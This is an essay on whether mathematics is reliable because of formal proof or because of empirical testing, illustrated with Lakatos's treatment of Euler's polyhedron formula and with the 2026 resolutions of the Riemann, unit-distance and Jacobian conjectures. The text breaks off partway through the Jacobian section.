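# Why mathematics yields reliable knowledge, and whether other fields can imitate it

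## Two explanations of why mathematics can be trusted

Mathematics is the study of numbers, shapes and other abstract structures. Mathematicians settle questions with proofs, which are arguments that lead step by step from agreed starting points to a conclusion. They call a proved statement a theorem. Theorems remain accepted for a long time. Euclid proved about 2,300 years ago that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and students still learn his argument as a correct proof, whereas the medicine and astronomy of his time survive mostly as history.

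Mathematicians and philosophers commonly explain the reliability of mathematics in one of two ways. On the formal account, mathematics is reliable because every result follows step by step from a few basic assumptions by fixed rules. On the empirical account, it is reliable because mathematicians constantly test their intuitions against examples, calculations, related results and applications. People who want the same certainty in another field need to know which of these practices to copy.

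### What "reliable" means here

In a reliable field, researchers accept few false results, they find and correct the errors that slip through, and their agreement lasts.

Mathematicians seem to do well on the first count. In *Proofs of false statements*, Cook (2008) asked whether mathematics has ever had a "major screw-up", meaning a flawed proof of a false statement that stood for a significant period. Cook had trouble thinking of examples, and doubted that anyone could seriously ask the same question about software. Cook was giving an impression, however, and did not count cases. The question also excludes flawed proofs of true statements, and Cook conceded that obscure areas probably contain many false theorems that nobody has cared to check.

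Correction can be slow. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical Mathematics*, give the example of the Dehn lemma, a statement about discs inside three-dimensional spaces. The first proof, published in 1910, contained an error, and a correct one did not appear until 1957. The damage was small because by then mathematicians were treating the lemma as an open question.

As for lasting agreement, Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, points to a large body of simple, widely understood mathematics that nobody will overthrow in the way Einstein overthrew Newton's theory of gravitation. Changes of definition are a partial exception. Scientific American's *Proofs and Guarantees* cites a theorem from two centuries ago that all functions are continuous (roughly, that their graphs have no jumps). The proof was sound for what mathematicians then meant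 by a function, but they now count any assignment of outputs to inputs as a function, which makes the theorem false.

### One small theorem, written twice

The sums 3 + 5 = 8, 7 + 9 = 16 and 11 + 21 = 32 suggest that two odd numbers always add up to an even one. Such a statement is a conjecture until someone proves or disproves it. A single counterexample, a case where the statement fails, disproves it. The similar conjecture that two primes always add up to an even number holds for 3 + 5, 5 + 7 and 11 + 13, but fails for 2 + 3.

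The statement about odd numbers can be proved with coins. If you arrange an odd number of coins in pairs, one is left over. The same happens with a second odd number of coins. The two leftover coins make a pair, so the combined heap consists only of pairs. This is an informal proof, which is an argument in ordinary language and symbols that leaves many steps to the reader. Here, for instance, the reader has to see that the argument works for any two odd numbers.

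We can also write the same proof as numbered steps, each with the rule that justifies it. A whole number is even if it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*, and odd if it equals 2*k* + 1.

1. *m* and *n* are odd. (Assumption.)
2. *m* = 2*a* + 1 for some whole number *a*. (Step 1, definition of "odd".)
3. *n* = 2*b* + 1 for some whole number *b*. (Step 1, definition of "odd".)
4. *m* + *n* = (2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1). (Steps 2 and 3, equals for equals.)
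5. *m* + *n* = (2*a* + 2*b*) + (1 + 1). (Step 4; order and grouping do not change a sum.)
6. *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b* + 1). (Step 5; 1 + 1 = 2, and 2 is a common factor.)
7. *a* + *b* + 1 is a whole number. (Sums of whole numbers are whole.)
8. *m* + *n* is even. (Steps 6 and 7, definition of "even".)

This is closer to a formal derivation, a proof in an artificial language in which every step follows a stated rule, so a machine can check it. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) lists what such a language needs: an alphabet of symbols, a grammar for forming sentences, some axioms (statements accepted without proof) and rules of deduction. One must also be able to decide in finite time whether a given proof is correct.

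The American mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, quoted in Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (2019), thought two rules were enough. "Inference" allows us to conclude *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". "Replacement" substitutes a particular thing for the variable in a general truth. Step 2 above uses each rule once. Replacement turns the definition "if *x* is odd, then *x* = 2*k* + 1 for some *k*" into a statement about *m*, and inference combines that statement with step 1. All that remains is to give the unknown *k* a name, *a*.

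Step 5 takes far more work. In the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for whole numbers, the rules for addition only let you compute one sum at a time. *Computational Platonism* (Asvin G, 2026) points out that *m* + *n* = *n* + *m*, as a claim about all numbers, is different in kind because it covers infinitely many sums. Proving it requires a further axiom, induction, by which a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and, whenever it holds for one number, also holds for the next.

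Even this small theorem becomes long when written out from the axioms. People who want complete derivations write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that checks each derivation. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the checking, and trust in the whole depends on that part. Translating an informal statement or proof into the program's language is called formalisation. Avigad and Harrison (2014) observe in *Formally Verified Mathematics* that mathematics lends itself to formalisation because its language is precise and its rules of argument are clear.

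### The formal account

The modern version goes back to the German mathematician David Hilbert, who in the 1920s set out to build mathematics on explicit axioms and clear rules that never lead to a contradiction. Granville explains that Hilbert asked only that the axioms make sense and be consistent, so they did not have to be self-evident truths. Hilbert also hoped for axioms strong enough to settle every mathematical question, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent finite set of axioms and rules yields every truth about the whole numbers, and that none can prove its own consistency. A machine can still check any derivation that someone writes down, which is all the formal account requires.

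But almost nobody writes derivations. Mac Lane answered that a published proof is a sketch, detailed enough to allow "a routine translation" into a formal one. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who wrote under one name, gave a similar answer. Authors stop adding detail once they judge from experience that the translation would be "no more than an exercise of patience", and if someone doubts the text, they rewrite it closer and closer to formal language until the doubt is gone. Hamami calls this the standard view and describes it as almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians. Philosophers still dispute whether informal proofs stand for formal ones, as *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) recounts.

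The account is attractive because it explains how mathematicians can settle any disagreement about a proof. They can split the doubtful step into smaller steps, and split those again, until each one either follows a rule or does not, so neither side has to trust the other's judgement. Two doctors who disagree about a drug, by contrast, can argue over the sample, the measurements and the statistics without ever reaching agreement. Gowers says that formal proof can in principle put a statement beyond any doubt, except doubt about very basic axioms or rules. Aaronson gives a more social reason in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*. People who use non-rigorous methods may know when to trust their own results, but this is much less clear to everyone else.

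### The empirical account

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam briefly stated the other explanation in *What Is Mathematical Truth?* (1975). He recalls how Leonhard Euler found that the sum of the reciprocals of the square numbers, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., equals π²/6. Euler's argument was not at all rigorous. According to Putnam, the result was indisputable because the sum and π²/6 agreed to 30 decimal places.

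Putnam extends the point to axioms, which are a bigger problem for the formal account because a derivation cannot justify the statements it starts from. In 1908 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo defended the axiom of choice, which lets one pick an element from each of infinitely many sets at once, against critics who objected that he had not proved it. He replied that mathematicians had long used it successfully in widely different fields, and listed theorems that seemed impossible to prove without it. Putnam thinks all of modern set theory owes its standing to success of this kind. The philosopher Imre Lakatos reached a related view by studying how counterexamples improved the proofs of one theorem about polyhedra.

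In the most ambitious recent version, Asvin G argues that mathematics is an experimental science whose experiments are computations. On this view, errors in single papers do little harm because mathematicians judge new claims against intuitions trained on many worked cases, and because they reuse important theorems so often that a false one would sooner or later produce a wrong answer elsewhere. Asvin G also observes that confidence in axioms comes in degrees. Almost nobody doubts that the Peano axioms are consistent. Mathematicians are a little less sure of the standard axioms of set theory, and less sure still of the stronger ones that some set theorists add. One such addition, the Reinhardt cardinals, was a serious proposal until Kenneth Kunen derived a contradiction from it. One would expect these differences in confidence if axioms are well-tested hypotheses, but they would be odd if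 axioms were truths that everyone simply knew.

Arithmetic also gives us reason to suspect that checking steps cannot fully explain why proofs are reliable. Suppose a careful reader judges each step of a proof correctly 99 times out of 100. The chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 400 steps it is under 2%, and a derivation from the axioms can run to thousands. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) grants that it is hard to see how mathematicians could meet the formal standard, given how fragile and complex derivations are. But he keeps the standard and looks for habits of mathematical practice that let people meet it.

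### What each account would lead one to expect

Many people combine the two explanations. The mathematician George Pólya wrote in *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics* that you have to guess a theorem before you prove it, and that guessing and proving "complete each other". *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) similarly argues that however people first intuit a mathematical truth, they must eventually establish it by deductive proof. In both views, intuition only finds the theorem and proof secures it, which a defender of the formal account can accept without conceding anything. On the full empirical account, testing and use also secure theorems, and would continue to do so even where the published proofs have gaps, so the two accounts lead to different expectations.

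The first difference concerns where errors should occur. If proof is what makes mathematics reliable, mistakes should gather in long arguments and in steps left to the reader, and a serious gap in a proof should mean a real chance that the theorem is false. If testing is what makes it reliable, flawed proofs could be common even though false theorems are rare, and the false ones should turn up where few people calculate examples or use the results. The historical evidence is hard to interpret because both explanations can fit the same episode. In 1934 the Italian geometer Francesco Severi asserted that a finite number of parameters is enough to describe certain classes of points on any smooth surface. In 1968 David Mumford showed that for some surfaces no finite number is enough. Jaffe and Quinn attribute the collapse of Severi's school to weak standards of proof. Asvin G notes that Severi's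 computations with specific surfaces were correct, and blames a notion of what happens "in general" that nobody had a procedure for testing.

Machine checking of old proofs should be more informative. If the standard view is right, formalising an accepted proof should be tedious but routine. A few slips would not count against this view, but a regular need for new ideas would, because the possibility of a translation that was never routine could hardly explain why people were right to trust the theorem. The empirical account predicts many gaps in the proofs, nearly all of them repairable, and very few false theorems among those that people use. A series of false but heavily used theorems would be strong evidence against it.

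If testing makes mathematics reliable, conjectures that have passed many varied tests should mostly turn out true, with or without a proof. Gowers describes the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Computers had confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but Gowers is more convinced by the fact that the number of ways to write an even number as such a sum is almost exactly what it would be if the primes were scattered at random, within certain constraints. This is a far more precise prediction than the conjecture itself, with many more chances to fail. As a warning, Gowers also notes that *e* raised to the power π√163 is 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., which anyone who stopped after twelve decimal places would take for a whole number. Jaffe and Quinn expect such surprises. They write that when people draw general conclusions from test cases,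 an effort to find real proofs would "inevitably turn up exceptions and limitations".

Finally, the two accounts differ on what another field would need in order to imitate mathematics. If the formal account is right, it would need an exact language, premises that everyone accepts and rules that anyone can check, and the main obstacle is the labour of writing everything out. If the empirical account is right, that labour would achieve little by itself. The field would need plenty of tests that are easy to run and repeat and that have clear outcomes, and researchers who build on each result often enough to notice when it is wrong.

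Five mathematical episodes provide evidence about the first three expectations: the long effort to correct Euler's formula for polyhedra, the fate of three widely believed conjectures, a false theorem that expert readers failed to catch, the error-ridden classification of finite simple groups, and a machine-checked proof that mathematicians accepted before they understood it. Four attempts outside mathematics (a formal argument for the existence of God, Socratic questioning, argument in groups, and debate before a judge) provide evidence about the last expectation, because each copies only some of what mathematicians do.

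## Euler's polyhedron formula: proofs improved by counterexamples

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. A cube has 8 vertices (corners), 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid on a square base has 5 vertices, 8 edges and 5 faces, and 5 − 8 + 5 is also 2. In 1750 Leonhard Euler proposed that every polyhedron follows this rule, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. The rule held for the prisms, pyramids and other solids he tried, so although he admitted that he had no strict proof, he wrote that "there can be no doubt that it holds good for any solid".

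Some solids don't satisfy Euler's formula, and mathematicians spent much of the nineteenth century working out which ones. Imre Lakatos used their work to argue for the empirical account. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), the first of four articles, retells the story as a classroom dialogue, with the real history in the footnotes.

### Cauchy's proof

The teacher in the dialogue presents a proof that the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811. The teacher imagines the polyhedron as hollow, with a surface of thin rubber.

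1. Flattening. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat without tearing it. The cube becomes a large square with a small square inside it and four lines joining their corners. It still has 8 vertices and 12 edges but only 5 faces, so the sum is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Triangulating. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the sum unchanged. The cube needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
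3. Removing triangles. Take the triangles away one at a time. A triangle with one edge on the outside takes one edge and one face with it. A triangle with two edges on the outside takes two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither removal changes the sum. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The sum was therefore 1 ever since the flattening, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

The removal step has a gap even for the cube. Removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face but no edges, which changes the sum. The sum can also change when triangles are removed only from the outside. Lakatos gives an order in which removing the eighth of the cube's ten triangles removes two edges and no vertex, leaving two separate triangles and a sum of 2. The proof works only if there is always an order that keeps the sum unchanged, and Cauchy took this for granted. According to Lakatos,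 nobody offered a proof of it until 1941.

Lakatos calls the middle triangle a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof (a lemma) but not the conclusion. The empirical account predicts gaps like this one, which lasted 130 years, did no harm and could be repaired. A global counterexample refutes the conclusion, and Euler's formula has several.

### Solids that break the formula

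The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published some of the counterexamples in 1812–13, soon after Cauchy's proof. A friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals had other crystals inside them, gave him the idea of a cube with a cubical hollow. This solid has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the formula gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. Cauchy's flattening step fails here because cutting a face out of the outer surface leaves the inner surface a closed box, which will not lie flat.

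A square picture frame breaks the formula in the other direction. Suppose it consists of four pieces of wood with diagonal joints at the corners. Each piece has four faces (front, back, outer side and inner side), which makes 16 in all. The frame has 8 vertices on the front, 8 on the back, and 32 edges, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Flattening fails again because, even with one face missing, the rubber still runs round both the opening and the wood, and cannot be laid flat without tearing. One of the pupils explains that flattening works only for solids that would inflate into a sphere. The frame would inflate into a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut.

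A small cube standing in the middle of a larger one gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This solid inflates into a sphere and passes the flattening step, but the triangulation step fails because the top of the larger cube is a square ring around the base of the smaller one. A line from the inner edge of the ring to the outer edge cuts the ring open but does not divide it in two, so it adds an edge without adding a face. Ring-shaped faces are easy to forget. In a 1960 book, the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus applied Euler's formula to a globe divided into countries and wrote that it held whatever the political situation. Lakatos objects that San Marino, which lies entirely inside Italy, is a counterexample.

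The two faults can also cancel out. If the front and back of the picture frame are rings without joints at the corners, the frame has 10 faces and 24 edges, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Someone testing the formula on this frame would count it as a success, although both flattening and triangulating fail on it.

### Responses to a counterexample

Lakatos names the ways mathematicians reacted. In monster-barring, they redefine "polyhedron" to exclude the awkward solid. The French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières was still doing this in 1890. He said that the hollow cube was really two polyhedra. He excluded the frame because any plane through a point in its opening cuts the wood in two separate places, which he thought could not happen with a true polyhedron. A pupil in Lakatos's dialogue asks sarcastically why they do not just define a polyhedron as a solid for which V − E + F = 2. That would protect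 the formula from counterexamples only by making it true by definition. *Euler’s theorem under the microscope* describes the proposal as fully circular.

In exception-barring, mathematicians accept the counterexamples and restrict the theorem. Lhuilier listed cavities, tunnels and ring-shaped faces as exceptions and seems to have thought the list complete. Twenty years later Johann Hessel added two tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) joined along an edge, for which 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Others restricted the theorem to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The formula holds for all of these, but the restriction also excludes other solids for which it holds. If you push one corner of an octahedron inwards, the solid is no longer convex, but it has as many vertices, edges and faces as before, so it still satisfies the formula.

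Lakatos prefers lemma-incorporation, in which the mathematician finds the step of the proof that fails and makes its success a condition of the theorem. The flattening step gives the condition that the polyhedron is "simple", meaning that it can be stretched flat after one face is removed. The triangulating step gives the condition that every face is "simply connected", meaning that any diagonal cuts it in two. The new theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron with simply connected faces. It covers the dented octahedron, and its conditions show why the formula fails for the frame and the stacked cubes. A different proof would have produced a different theorem. Joseph Gergonne's proof, for example, relies on a view through one transparent face, so it covers only solids that have a face from which the whole inside is visible.

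Euler used neither condition when he proposed the formula. Mathematicians found them by examining Cauchy's proof after counterexamples had shown where it failed. This illustrates Lakatos's claim that mathematicians correct their concepts and their proofs together. He argues that informal mathematics grows by "the incessant improvement of guesses by speculation and criticism", much as an empirical science does. He also doubts that the process reaches certainty. One pupil brings up the cylinder, which has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so that 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 rather than 2. Yet it satisfies both conditions as worded. It can be laid flat once its base is removed, and the requirement that every diagonal cut a face in two is met because its faces have no diagonals. The class can dismiss the cylinder as a joke, which is monster-barring again, or write down one more assumption that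 nobody had noticed, without knowing whether it is the last.

The real history was slower and less rational than the dialogue, as Lakatos says in his footnotes. For decades mathematicians ignored the counterexamples, barred them or listed them without going back to the proof. In 1858, Louis Poinsot still did not know about the picture-frame counterexample, which Lhuilier had published 45 years earlier.

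Lakatos credits the first deliberate use of his preferred method to Philipp Seidel, who in 1847 applied it to a different theorem of Cauchy's. Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, thinks this example shows the method more clearly than the polyhedra do. In 1821 Cauchy argued that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a function *f*, then *f* is continuous too. But Joseph Fourier had already shown that the waves sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − ... add up to a function with jumps. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel called this an exception and restricted himself to a safe class of functions. Seidel instead used the counterexample to find the faulty step in the proof. Let *s*ₙ be the sum of the first *n* functions. To show that *f*(*y*) is close to *f*(*x*) when *y* is close to *x*, the proof compares *f*(*y*) with *s*ₙ(*y*),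 then *s*ₙ(*y*) with *s*ₙ(*x*), and finally *s*ₙ(*x*) with *f*(*x*). All three differences have to be small for the same *n*. Cauchy's assumptions provide a suitable *n* for each *y* separately, but the proof needs one that works for every *y* near *x*. Seidel added this condition, now called uniform convergence, to the theorem, and it became a basic concept of the subject.

### What Lakatos leaves out

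The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman agrees that logic does not directly explain how mathematics grew or what mathematicians do from day to day. But he objects that Lakatos describes discovery and neglects the logical structure that makes an argument a proof.

According to Feferman, ordinary logic can describe all of Lakatos's moves. Euler's conjecture says that everything that is *A* (a polyhedron) is also *B* (satisfies the formula). An informal proof replaces this with two claims: that everything that is *A* has certain further properties, and that anything with those properties is *B*. A counterexample shows that at least one of these claims is false. The picture frame refutes the claim that every polyhedron can be flattened, so *A* has to be narrowed. Fourier's series shows that the properties Cauchy listed don't guarantee *B*, so more must be added. Both repairs aim to make the conclusion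 follow from the argument. Lakatos offers many examples of improved proofs but no criterion for improvement, and Feferman suspects that he avoided stating one because it would have brought back the deductive picture he wanted to reject.

Feferman also denies that the guessing goes on for ever. Mathematicians normally stop when they complete a proof. Later generations may generalise the result or reinterpret it, but that doesn't refute it. He says that in the history of number theory, criticism of proofs has never led anyone to revise the concept of a whole number.

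Feferman's last objection matters most for the question of reliability. He thinks that everything in Lakatos's idea of proof applies equally to any "more or less convincing argument". Lawyers and historians also meet counterexamples and adjust their claims. If they use the same method, the method alone cannot explain why mathematicians reach firmer results. Aberdein and Ashton (2023), in *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice*, welcome the resemblance. They cite the philosopher Ian Dove, who holds that replies to counterexamples belong to a proof just as replies to objections belong to an ordinary argument. This may well describe mathematics correctly, but it does not explain why mathematical results are firmer.

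### An exact definition

Another objection is that the theorem kept changing only because nobody had said exactly what a polyhedron was. In the 1890s, Henri Poincaré gave a much deeper proof using what is now called topology, the study of properties that stretching and bending don't change. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) goes through Lakatos's examples in these terms. The number V − E + F, called the Euler characteristic, depends only on the shape the surface would take if inflated, as long as no face is a ring. It is 2 for a sphere and 0 for a torus, and each further tunnel lowers it by 2.

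The earlier counterexamples now fit the theorem. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each of which would inflate into a sphere, so its sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The surface of the frame with joints is a torus, so its sum is 0. For the stacked cubes, one extra edge cuts open the ring-shaped face, which gives 16 − 25 + 11 = 2. In this form the theorem has stopped changing. Any new solid either falls outside the definition or has the predicted Euler characteristic, unless there is a mistake in the derivation.

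Lakatos could fairly reply that somebody still had to choose this definition, and that the choice depended on decades of failed proofs. But he would still face a problem that Currie (1979) points out in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*. If mathematicians may stretch "polyhedron" to include the frame, what stops somebody from stretching it to include continuous functions and asking how many edges they have? Currie suggests that an extension is good if it leads to interesting new conjectures, but he admits that this is hardly a satisfactory answer. The frame at least passes his test, because taking it seriously helped lead mathematicians from a formula for some solids to a formula for all closed surfaces.

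The case is awkward for the standard view, because nobody could have routinely translated Cauchy's proof into a formal derivation. At the time, a polyhedron was usually defined as a solid with plane faces, and the flattening step does not work for all such solids. Repairing the proof required new concepts. The formal account still works well as a standard for proofs, because anyone who tried to write out the flattening step in full would have had to state its assumptions and would probably have noticed the gap.

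The empirical account explains how the errors came to light, but Euler's tests misled him, probably because people had mostly looked at convex solids, as one of Lakatos's pupils says. Using the formula did not expose the mistake either. Crelle's textbook of 1826–27 still "proved" the formula for all polyhedra, and readers who applied it to cubes and pyramids got correct answers. Testing and use supported the formula only for the kinds of solids people tried. The counterexamples showed that it does not hold for all polyhedra, but by themselves they produced only Lhuilier's incomplete list of exceptions. Mathematicians needed the proof to find out what the exceptions had in common.

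Part of the answer to Feferman's question may be that these counterexamples are clear and quick to check. Anyone can count the corners of a picture frame in a minute. Two people who get different totals must disagree about what counts as a face or an edge, and they can settle that with a definition. A historian who offers a counterexample to a theory of revolutions usually has to defend the facts of the case as well as the meaning of "revolution".

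## Belief without proof: the Riemann, unit-distance and Jacobian conjectures

Mathematicians usually have an opinion about whether a statement is true long before anyone proves it. They need one because a problem can take years, and looking for a proof often involves quite different work from looking for a counterexample. Gowers considers the ability to judge what is probably true a basic skill of research. If the empirical account is right, these judgements should be good, at least for conjectures that have passed many different tests.

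In 2026 mathematicians and AI systems settled three famous conjectures, except for the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture. A proof in November showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true, as most experts had thought. The unit-distance conjecture was false, which surprised nearly everyone who worked on it. The Jacobian conjecture was false in three or more dimensions, where opinion had been unsettled.

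### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 168 of them up to 1,000 and 78,498 up to a million. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, gives their average density: near a large number *x*, about one number in log *x* is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up these densities gives an estimate, li(*x*), of the number of primes up to *x*, which mathematicians write as π(*x*). For a million the estimate is about 78,627, which is 129 too many.

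The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never exceeds a fixed multiple of √*x* log *x*. Random processes produce errors of roughly this size. In *n* tosses of a coin, the number of heads typically differs from *n*/2 by an amount on the order of √*n*. So the hypothesis means, roughly, that the primes are spread about as evenly as they would be if they had been placed at random.

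Bernhard Riemann stated the conjecture differently in 1859, using the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + ..., extended to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine the error in the count of primes. Some zeros lie at the negative even numbers and are easy to find. Riemann calculated a few of the others, found that their real part was 1/2, and suggested that this might be true of all the others. According to *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (Trefethen, 2026), if some zero had a real part β greater than 1/2, the error would exceed a constant times *x*^β/log *x* again and again as *x* grew.

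Riemann calculated between three and five zeros by hand. *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12* (Platt and Trudgian, 2020) reports a computer check of the lowest 12,363,153,437,138, which covers every zero with an imaginary part up to about 3 × 10¹². All of them have real part 1/2. The program used interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding error at each step, so the result is a theorem for this range.

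In August 2026, while the Riemann hypothesis was still open, Trefethen asked whether trillions of confirmed zeros made it "99.9999999999% proved" and answered, "Of course not." But he argues that they limit how much an exception could matter, because the higher up an exception lies, the less it affects the primes. An exception beyond the first 10¹³ zeros would change the count of primes so little that he doubts current computers could detect it.

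Gowers describes better reasons experts had for confidence than the number of zeros checked. There are theoretical grounds for expecting any exception to lie near places where the zeta function is unusually large, and such places are rare among the low zeros. Andrew Odlyzko therefore examined 175 million consecutive zeros at a height of around 10²⁰, where an exception was more likely, and found none. Mathematicians had also derived many surprising consequences from the hypothesis. They later proved a good number of these by other means and never disproved one. The spacing of the zeros matched a formula from random matrix theory, which led to precise predictions that computer calculations confirmed. Mathematicians had also already proved the corresponding hypothesis for several related zeta functions.

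Mathematicians had proved that at least 40% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2, and Gowers's colleague Aled Walker found this the most convincing evidence that all of them do. He argued that the zeta function is a very natural object, so one would expect its zeros either to all lie exactly on the line or to scatter around it, and that it is much harder to imagine a natural set that lies mostly on the line with a few strays.

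Not every mathematician believed the Riemann hypothesis. Ivić made the case against it in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, while granting that most people believed it for valid reasons. Odlyzko had no firm opinion even after his own computations, because the zeta function settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly that zeros near 10²⁰ may not be typical of those much higher up. *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) replied that the published doubts mostly had the form "it would be surprising if ...", and tried to show that these things were not surprising. It also invited a companion paper on the lack of good reasons to believe the hypothesis. In 2023 Gowers, who is not a specialist in the area, gave the hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released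 a machine-checked proof of the hypothesis.

### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each point inside it has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős got more pairs of points at distance 1 by shrinking the grid. Two grid points are √65 apart if the squares of the horizontal and vertical steps between them add up to 65. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and either number in each sum can be the horizontal step, with each step going in either direction, a point well inside the grid has 16 partners at this distance. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about 8*n* pairs. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways, which gives 32 partners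 and about 16*n* pairs. Larger grids leave room for numbers with still more such sums.

In this way the number of pairs grows like *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*), where *c* is a constant. The *c*/log log *n* term shrinks towards zero, so the growth is only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, the number of pairs is below *n* to that power once *n* is large enough.

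Nearly everyone agreed with him, although the best upper limit they could prove, a multiple of *n*^(4/3) from 1984, was much weaker. According to OpenAI (2026), the evidence for the conjecture included proofs that it holds, in a certain sense, for "most" other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Nobody had improved on the grid in 80 years.

Gowers had a further reason, which he describes in a paper with eight other mathematicians, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Erdős had also asked how few different distances *n* points can have between them. The points form about *n*²/2 pairs, so if no single distance can occur much more than *n* times, there must be nearly *n* different distances. The unit-distance conjecture therefore implies that there are nearly *n* different distances, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved.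 Gowers assumed that a proof of the unit-distance conjecture would come too, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit-distance conjecture. The disproof shows that there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0. The number theorist Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

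The construction generalises the grid. Each point of the grid corresponds to a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and two points are 1 apart if their difference has absolute value 1. The new proof replaces these numbers with richer number systems and proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Take a number system in which each element has *f* complex coordinates instead of one. Its elements form a regular lattice in a space of high dimension.
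2. Find many elements that have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. Call them unit steps.
3. Take all lattice points in a large bounded region. From most of them, a unit step leads to another point in the region.
4. Keep one coordinate of each point and throw away the rest. This puts the points in the plane without any two landing on the same spot, and points that differ by a unit step are now exactly 1 apart.

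As *f* increases, the numbers of points and unit steps both grow exponentially. The number of partners per point therefore grows as a fixed power of the number of points, whereas in Erdős's grid it grows more slowly than any such power. Number theorists already had the theory to show that suitable number systems exist.

Several of the mathematicians who checked the proof tried to explain why nobody had found it before. Sawin points out that the obvious first move is to replace the grid with a single other number system and take larger and larger regions of it. Every choice of system gives Erdős's old result again, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The improvement appears only with a sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself and had thought of increasing the complexity, but he considered it "a very scary dynamic"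 that often fails. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's, if they had been looking, but they had no particular reason to look.

This makes the 80 years without a better arrangement weaker evidence for the conjecture. Thomas Bloom thinks that most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove the conjecture. The lack of a counterexample made them more confident that it was true, which kept them from searching for one.

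Experiments with small sets of points would not have helped much either. The guaranteed number of pairs, *n*^1.014, overtakes the 16*n* pairs from a shrunken grid only when *n* reaches about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the same month, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) refuted another well-known conjecture, that a finite set of numbers must have nearly as many different sums, or nearly as many different products, as its size allows.

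### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves points using formulas that contain only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another undoes it by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*).

The Jacobian determinant of a map is a number calculated from the derivatives of its formulas. It measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point, and it is negative if the map also turns the region into its mirror image. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends points that are close together to different places, but it may still send points that are far apart to the same place. For example, the map from (*x*, *y*) to (*e*^*x* cos *y*, *e*^*x* sin *y*) never has determinant zero, but it sends (0, 0) and (0, 2π) to the same point. This map is not polynomial, and its determinant varies from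 place to place. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse, and the Jacobian conjecture is that it must.

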